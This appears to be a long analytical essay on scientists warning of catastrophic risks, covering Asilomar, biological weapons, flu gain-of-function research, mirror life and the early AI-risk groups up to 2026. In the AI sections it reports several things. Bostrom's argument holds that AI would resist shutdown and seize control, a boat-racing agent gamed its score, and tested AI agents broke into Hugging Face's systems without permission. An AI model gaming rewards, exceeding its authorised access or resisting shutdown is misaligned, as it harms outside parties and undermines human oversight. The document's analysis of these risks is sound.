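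The strongest argument for the pause is that it disrupted little research and was easy to undo. It lasted about seven months and covered a small class of experiments, and the people who wrote the guidelines expected to relax them. The 1976 swine flu programme, by contrast, vaccinated tens of millions of Americans against an epidemic that never came. The biologists also improved general laboratory safety. Chemists had been moving into the field without training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked experienced colleagues. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count the better habits among Asilomar's most important results, although improving them was hardly anyone's reason for calling the meeting.

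In 1977, while Congress was considering laws to control the research, Berg had doubts about whether he would speak up if he had the choice again, according to the magazine Distillations. Neither house voted on any of the bills. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) counted avoiding restrictive laws among the benefits of having spoken up, though it is a benefit mainly if one thinks scientists should have been regulating themselves.

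### The public, and people who mean harm

The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA has many critics. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared it to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he also opposed making NIH the regulator, since it was paying for the experiments. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation, much more than any particular rule. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the meeting's reputation may have made scientists worse at considering the rest of the world's concerns.

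In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted some recombinant DNA research and appointed a review board made up mostly of people who were not scientists. The board listened to both sides for months, then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This was almost the same answer the experts had reached, which weakens both the claim that only experts could have handled the question and the claim that leaving the public out changed the answer.

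The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda as well. Berg and Singer explain that time at Asilomar was short and that more speculative uses of the technology seemed premature. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* notes that many people also thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development of such weapons, had largely settled the matter. In 1982, NIH's advisers cited the convention when they declined to add a ban of their own.

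The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but was secretly building a very large weapons programme, partly to exploit the new genetics. The scientists at Asilomar therefore overrated the risk of an accident and set aside a misuse that was already under way. It is harder to say what 150 biologists could have done about a secret programme, though one working group did call for a treaty against military uses. David Baltimore says that natural organisms still make better weapons than engineered ones, and that the fear of engineered weapons probably took attention away from natural ones.

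### Meselson and the end of the American weapons

The United States had given up its own biological weapons a few years earlier, and admirers of small groups often credit one biologist, Matthew Meselson of Harvard. In 1963 he advised the government's arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, where his hosts told him that germ weapons were far cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them, because a country that already has nuclear weapons gains nothing when poorer countries learn to kill on the same scale. He spent years making this argument to officials and helped collect about 5,000 scientists' signatures on a petition.

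In 1969 Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague of the biologist Matthew Meselson, became President Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that Meselson and Kissinger ran into each other at an airport while Kissinger was looking into biological weapons. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would renounce these weapons, and it destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

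There were many other reasons for the decision. A nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and foreign governments were criticising the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review. Nixon's advisers overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, given the nuclear arsenal. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes.

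Military doubts about the weapons are the most popular rival explanation. The government said that the weapons were unpredictable. Yet *Biological warfare*, a review by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had finally paid off. So the generals' problem was less that the weapons didn't work than that they had no good occasion to use them, which is quite close to what Meselson had been telling people. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had "little hesitation" once the matter was in front of him. This suggests that Nixon probably did not need much persuading, although someone had to raise the matter with him.

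Meselson has a better claim to have influenced a smaller decision. The November announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins, which are non-living poisons made by living things. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that toxins had little military value and that an exception would make the whole renunciation look insincere, and in February 1970 Nixon gave them up too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says that this happened "because of one man", but that is an interviewer introducing his guest, and the State Department had also favoured a ban. Still, this case has three features that the airport story lacks: officials were divided, the argument came from a known person at the right moment, and the president chose the option that this person had recommended.

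The effect on global risk is mixed. One large arsenal disappeared, and the American example made the 1972 treaty possible. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* also examines unintended consequences. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme under cover of it, apparently in part because some Soviet officials assumed the American renunciation was a trick. Meselson sometimes misjudged that programme. In the 1980s he found the Soviet explanation of an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk plausible, but he later led the investigation that traced the outbreak to a leak from a military laboratory.

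### More transmissible flu

In 2011, biologists argued about the risks of both accident and misuse when two teams found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. The US government's biosecurity advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), first recommended that the journals leave out the methods. The board dropped that recommendation after seeing revised papers, and both were published in 2012.

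Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012. They ended it a year later, and NIH reopened the funding a month after that, according to a timeline by the campaign group Third World Network. By then the critics seemed to have lost.

In May 2014 two epidemiologists, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried again. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, under which an experiment that endangers human life needs a humanitarian benefit that safer methods could not provide. They also estimated that ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. This is what one gets from a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year:

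1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%.

Most such infections would not spread further. But when the possible result is a pandemic, Marc Lipsitch says in Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*, "Even a small chance is something you have to weigh very heavily". Fouchier replied that his laboratory took far more precautions than the laboratories behind that infection rate. The funding did not change over the next few weeks.

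Then the government's own laboratories had a bad summer.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Lipsitch and Galvani publish their case |
| June | The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reveals that dozens of its staff may have been exposed to live anthrax |
| 8 July | Officials announce the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus |
| 11 July | The CDC reveals that it sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 |
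| 14 July | The Cambridge Working Group publishes its statement |
| 17 October | The White House pauses new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |

The Cambridge Working Group (2014), a group of scientists including Lipsitch, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Their statement opens with laboratory accidents and adds that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. Very few such incidents infect anybody. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2014) listed 18 initial supporters, several of whom had served on the NSABB. NIH had dismissed 11 members of that board the day before.

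A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon answered that researchers could do this work safely and that existing rules were adequate. The camps were less distinct than they sounded. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes a comment by two scientists who had signed the Cambridge statement although neither supported a moratorium. One had also signed the rival statement. Both wanted the discussion that each side was calling for. The number of signatures on the Cambridge statement therefore exaggerates how many people wanted the experiments stopped.

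The accidents clearly determined when the pause came. Lipsitch and Galvani had made nearly the same argument in May without result, and at a board meeting in October, according to the minutes in NSABB (2014), a Dr Stanley told members that the summer's incidents had prompted the calls for a review. But none of the accidents involved a virus that anyone had made more transmissible. The obvious response to misplaced smallpox and live anthrax is to search the freezers and retrain the staff, and the government did that too. Someone had to connect such mistakes with a different and more worrying kind of research, and the critics had been doing so since 2011. The most plausible explanation is that the accidents made action urgent and the critics directed it at this research. If the Cambridge group had never formed, some of the same people would probably have made the connection as individuals,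 though perhaps less effectively.

The group got much of the process it had asked for. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and in 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. NIH, which had already let some of the halted projects resume, ended the pause in December 2017. A special panel now had to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them, and it later cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work to continue. The pause had applied only to American funding. Chinese scientists had published similar experiments on another bird flu in 2013, and a single laboratory abroad could still create the risk for everybody, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

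Later events also provide little evidence about who was right. No enhanced flu virus is known to have caused an outbreak, but even if Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate is correct, ten laboratories would have had about an 82% chance of getting through the decade without a single infection.

American policy has since become much stricter, more because of COVID-19 than because of the Cambridge group. President Trump's administration blames the pandemic on a laboratory leak in Wuhan, though scientists still disagree about its origin. In May 2025 he signed an executive order that cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and some other countries. It also ordered a suspension of such work in the United States until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. NIH told researchers that summer to suspend dozens of projects in whole or in part, and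 the deadline passed in September without a new policy. The people who wrote the order could have drawn on the group's vocabulary and proposals from 2014, but it would be a stretch to say the group caused what a different government did after a pandemic.

### A warning thirty years early

Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should make them unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have poor defences against mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat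 them.

The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of them write in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that such organisms could exist within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. These included Kate Adamala, the first author. Like Berg, these scientists gave up something they wanted, but they did so at least a decade before anyone could do the experiment. Berg's colleagues were ready to start within weeks.

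This may not be dissent either. Hardly any specialists had thought about the danger, so there was no settled view to dissent from, and the group may have created the consensus that others will have to argue against. Chemists' most common reservation is about which research to restrict. Mirror molecules on their own could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a rule that stopped work on the machinery for making them would give up those benefits to prevent something that may never be feasible.

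The group asked funders to say that they would not pay for the creation of mirror bacteria. It also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which uses philanthropic money to bring scientists and officials together. *Science* published the article alongside a long technical report. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore among the planned hosts of follow-up meetings. Adamala took the case to the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, which WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) covered. Later that year, UNESCO's advisers recommended a nonbinding, precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, a commentary on a workshop about the biosafety of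 mirror life, treat the question as one for society as well as for biologists, much as Asilomar's critics wanted in 1975.

People heard the warning quickly, and some scientists changed their plans because of it. It may never become clear whether the warning is right, because the group wants nobody to do the experiment that would settle the question. James Smith, the fund's director, told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that one more person working on the subject could make a huge difference and could become their country's policy expert within weeks or months. He has an interest in recruiting people, but he is probably right about how quickly someone could become that expert. This is the argument from neglect again, and it is not evidence for or against the danger being real.

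### A warning that al-Qaeda noticed

Public warnings also reach people who would like to cause the catastrophe. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote a message about biological and chemical weapons. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", he wrote, as translated in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The enemy's repeated talk of how easy they were to make had struck him. The message was on a computer used by Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, which a journalist in Kabul bought after American forces killed Atif in November 2001. Al-Zawahiri and Atif had started a weapons programme in May 1999, the month after the message.

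This is unusually direct evidence that a warning backfired, because the person it influenced says so himself, privately, to a colleague. The backfire was small in scale. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon. The group might also have got the idea elsewhere, since a Japanese cult's deadly nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 had been widely reported. The warnings came mostly from American officials, such as the Defense Secretary who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to threaten a city, but a dissenting group that stressed how cheap and easy a weapon was to make could have had the same effect.

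The mirror-life scientists ran less of this risk when they published. Smith estimates that making a mirror bacterium from today's starting point would cost $500 million to $1 billion, more than a hundred thousand times what al-Zawahiri had to spend. The expense will offer less protection as the technology gets cheaper.

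## Case history of the early AI-risk groups

Some people who heard the warnings about advanced AI responded by founding AI companies. The groups that first argued that AI could cause human extinction may therefore have helped to bring that danger closer, as well as to convince governments of it.

### Fourteen years on the margins

Before any of these groups existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in a 1965 essay that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For the next 35 years, hardly anyone tried to work out how to meet that condition.

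Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two donors. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless somebody first learned how to give it the right goals, and the institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) took up that problem instead. In 2005 Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI studied AI among many other risks, and being part of a university made it easier for academics to take the worry about AI seriously.

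Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on Yudkowsky's work and gave the argument its best-known form:

1. People may build a machine far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, perhaps soon after they build one that matches humans, because the machine could help to improve itself.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so the machine would not automatically want what people want.
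3. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A machine with the wrong goal and a large enough lead could therefore take control from humans for good.

Small versions of the wrong-goal problem are common. Nautilus describes an OpenAI model that was supposed to learn boat racing by maximising its score, but instead learned to spin in circles hitting bonus targets, which scored more than finishing the race. Many critics of Bostrom accept examples like this but doubt the first and last steps of his argument.

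A few specialists had noticed the argument before *Superintelligence* came out. The 2010 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses Yudkowsky's ideas about "friendly AI". In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the next instalment he thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI, among others, for reading drafts. Within a year of the book's publication, the argument had reached both Musk and Altman, who would go on to co-found OpenAI.

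### Puerto Rico and the money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people worried about extinction at a meeting in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark had started the institute the year before with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and had become concerned after reading Yudkowsky. The guests included Musk, Bostrom and founders of DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build general AI. Unlike Asilomar, the meeting was closed to journalists.

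The open letter that came out of the meeting called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, the most alarming part of the minority's concern, which probably helps explain why the majority could endorse it. Thousands of people signed, including many leading researchers. Musk gave $10 million within days, and by the summer the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, mostly at universities.

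The largest donor took longer to convince. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised against giving it money. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That year he published an essay explaining that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. This is unusually good evidence of persuasion, because he wrote down his position before and after.

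Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 for a centre at Berkeley under Russell, about £13 million to FHI in 2018, and $55 million in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Jason Matheny, the think tank's first director, had worked at FHI. He later worked at the White House and then became president of RAND. Grant records and Matheny's career link a philosophy institute to the American government, but we cannot tell from them what officials would have thought without him.

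### One sentence and two state institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so he was not an outsider to the field. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a small organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nautilus lists Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio among hundreds of signatories, together with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

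Those three executives had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a week before the statement appeared. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

The clearest link between the early groups and these institutes is their staff, because governments hired people who held the dissenting view to lead the work of testing it. Jade Leung, who had led research at FHI's centre for the governance of AI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. The American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had written papers with MIRI researchers and founded the organisation from which the testing group METR grew. According to Nautilus, Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, puts the chance of everyone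 dying as a result of superintelligence at about 50%.

The British and American AI safety institutes test models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, and FHI closed in April 2024. By then its former members had more influence in London and Washington than at Oxford.

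### The companies

The charge that the early AI-risk groups' work backfired begins with DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Legg and Hassabis used the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference to reach Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, and that Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first major investor, and Tallinn and Musk invested later.

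Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Musk. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. Some of OpenAI's staff, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, left over the company's direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part.

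The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thus each started a company because they did not trust the previous one with a dangerous technology. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get money when general AI was a disreputable subject, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was there and should know, but he was also teasing a man who thinks OpenAI may kill everyone, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman's email and blog posts of 2015 are better evidence, since he wrote them at the time. They show that fear of AI was part of his reasoning, and the blog posts link that fear to Bostrom's book and, through the acknowledgments, to MIRI.

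Yudkowsky considered the launch of OpenAI a disaster. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but that backing one was also a form of proliferation. Amodei and his colleagues reply that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, people who worry about it should be among the leaders. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 to avoid speeding up progress. It now competes with OpenAI to have the most capable models.

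Defenders of the groups argue that the companies, or others like them, would have appeared without their help. Google started a neural-network team in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and technology firms began hiring many researchers in the field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and none of these developments depended on MIRI or FHI.

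This reply is convincing about the technology but less so about its timing. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but was too cautious to release it. It rushed one out in early 2023 under pressure from ChatGPT, which had attracted many millions of users and came from a company founded partly out of fear of Google. Some other start-up might well have put the same pressure on Google within a year or two, so the groups may have sped up the race by as little as a few months or as much as a few years.

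A method from safety research also contributed to commercial AI. In 2017, Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a paper on training AI systems with human judgments of their behaviour, which they saw as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano, who knows the work well but has a stake in how it is judged, argued in 2023 that it had probably sped up commercial AI a little, that others would soon have found similar methods, and that the benefit to safety was larger.

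People from these circles once had formal power over a company they had helped. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors responsible, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the effective altruism movement, which had taken up AI risk. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. This was an imperfect test, because the directors had not accused him of any particular breach of safety, but it counts against the hope that worried people who help found a company will have control over it later.

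### Alarm in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was the best known of several incidents that year in which agents accessed outside systems without permission. According to Mother Jones, the agents tended to put a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted. This is the same problem as in the boat-racing case, but this time it harmed another company.

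On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew over 110 million views and became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He had worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before joining Anthropic, which directly links MIRI to the most widely read warning about AI so far.

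Some specialists disagreed. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems are nowhere near humans' general abilities. Others suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, as opponents. Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside it almost as employees do, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. The companies then signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work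 with outside auditors or evaluators. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

Judging by the dates, Coxon deserves credit for only part of this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan for a bill to ban superintelligence by 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, which is a short time to settle a new company policy, and it also followed a summer of break-ins. Coxon and Hubinger did clearly inform the public. Axios describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of extinction, 26 years after Yudkowsky founded his institute and three years after the heads of the companies signed a statement about that risk.

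### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If AI systems are already speeding up AI development, the first step in Bostrom's argument becomes more plausible. Four METR researchers tried to measure this at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

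thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main public evidence. Anthropic keeps an index that combines its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

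The researchers also interviewed about 15 staff and looked at internal surveys. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be consistent with a doubling. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it about twice as fast. People can also easily misjudge their own productivity, and METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret.

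METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress over the next year. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and how far its conclusions relied on them.

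Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the evidence was commercially valuable and that publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. Szilárd made the same case for secrecy in 1939. The argument is reasonable, but also very convenient for a company with competitors. Showing the full report to people who are neither rivals nor the public could satisfy both concerns, and thezvi suggests that Congress should demand it.

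The episode did correct something Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

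### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to these companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

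The small size of the field makes such ties hard to avoid. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI, another company that METR assesses.

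METR's record is better than these ties would suggest. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, the review criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. METR publicly contradicted the company again in November, but its finding of rapid progress may have been less unwelcome, because a company about to sell shares may be glad to have an outsider confirm that its products are improving twice as fast as before. The May review is better evidence of independence because its criticisms offered Anthropic no such benefit with investors.

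The bigger problem is that METR depends on companies' permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and redactions made little difference to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. By November, redactions covered most of the best evidence. A company's right to redact will matter more as AI research becomes more automated, because the facts that matter most for safety will often be the ones that competitors most want.

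Repeating METR's study elsewhere could test its result. OpenAI published a study of its own models later in November and, Mother Jones reports, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may be accelerating more than OpenAI, or the measures may be too crude to compare. OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic allowed METR to release, but OpenAI was assessing itself.

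Both companies have since given more outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team, which has six people according to Mother Jones, was getting "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so.

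In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages. She argues that informal conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Based on the published terms, Altman has not kept his September promise, though he has gone further than any law required.

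On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also begun waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading company.

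METR's report did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, ten days before METR published. Anthropic's managers had been talking to METR since August, though, so the investigation may have influenced them privately. The article also complains that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates if the company let them.

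### Without the groups

Visible progress in AI could explain both the companies and the worry about extinction, so the argument that the companies would have arisen anyway may apply to the worry too. The public paid little attention to AI extinction from 2000 to 2022, while MIRI and FHI were making their case, but a great deal within months of ChatGPT's release. Attention jumped again in 2026, after the break-ins.

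Hinton's change of mind is the best place to look for the groups' influence, because it did so much to make the subject respectable. He had known about Bostrom's argument for years. The *New Yorker* described the two talking at a 2015 meeting in London, where Hinton said he didn't expect the kind of AI Bostrom described before 2070 and was pessimistic about how people would use it. He stayed at Google for another eight years, and when he left he said recent language models had convinced him the danger was much nearer. Bengio has likewise said that he knew the arguments, partly from a book by Russell, but did not take them seriously enough until ChatGPT. The groups had supplied the argument, but both men accepted it only when the technology persuaded them.

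| Link | Best rival explanation | Likely course without the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention to the idea, 2000–2014 | Good had published it in 1965 | Scattered essays and almost no full-time researchers |
| Puerto Rico and the first grants, 2015 | AI was improving quickly | Research on making AI reliable, with little on losing control of it |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | The 2012 breakthrough drew in investors | A similar race, perhaps a year or two later, among different companies |
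| Hinton and Bengio speak out, 2023 | New language models surprised them | Much the same, with less prior work to draw on |
| The extinction statement, 2023 | ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation | An open letter about several harms, probably without the word "extinction" |
| State institutes, 2023 | Governments wanted to respond to ChatGPT | Testing for cyberattacks and weapons, somewhat later and with other staff |
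| Alarm and calls to slow down, 2026 | AI agents broke into real companies | Demands for better security, and fewer for a general slowdown |

The last column is guesswork, but it suggests that progress and accidents explain when people became alarmed, while the groups better explain what alarmed them. A startling chatbot could just as easily have led to a debate confined to jobs, fraud and surveillance. The dispute over flu experiments in 2014 followed the same pattern.

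The link through experienced staff is harder to dismiss. The new state institutes needed such people in 2023, and someone had to go into Anthropic in August 2026 knowing what to ask for. These people existed because donors had funded the field when few others thought it worthwhile. Governments and companies could have trained their own, but that would have taken years, and AI would have kept advancing in the meantime.

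### Debate, law and risk

The groups' influence on debate is large and well documented. A view that Yudkowsky and a few others held in 2000 now has the public support of two of the founders of modern AI and, in some form, of the heads of the largest AI companies. (How many ordinary AI researchers share it, and how well the groups have forecast events, are separate matters.)

The groups have had much less influence on law. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In California, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed a weaker law that requires large developers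 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Because the organisation had backed a specific bill, one can compare it with the later law and see how much survived. At the federal level, the main achievements of 2026 are a voluntary accord and a proposed ban.

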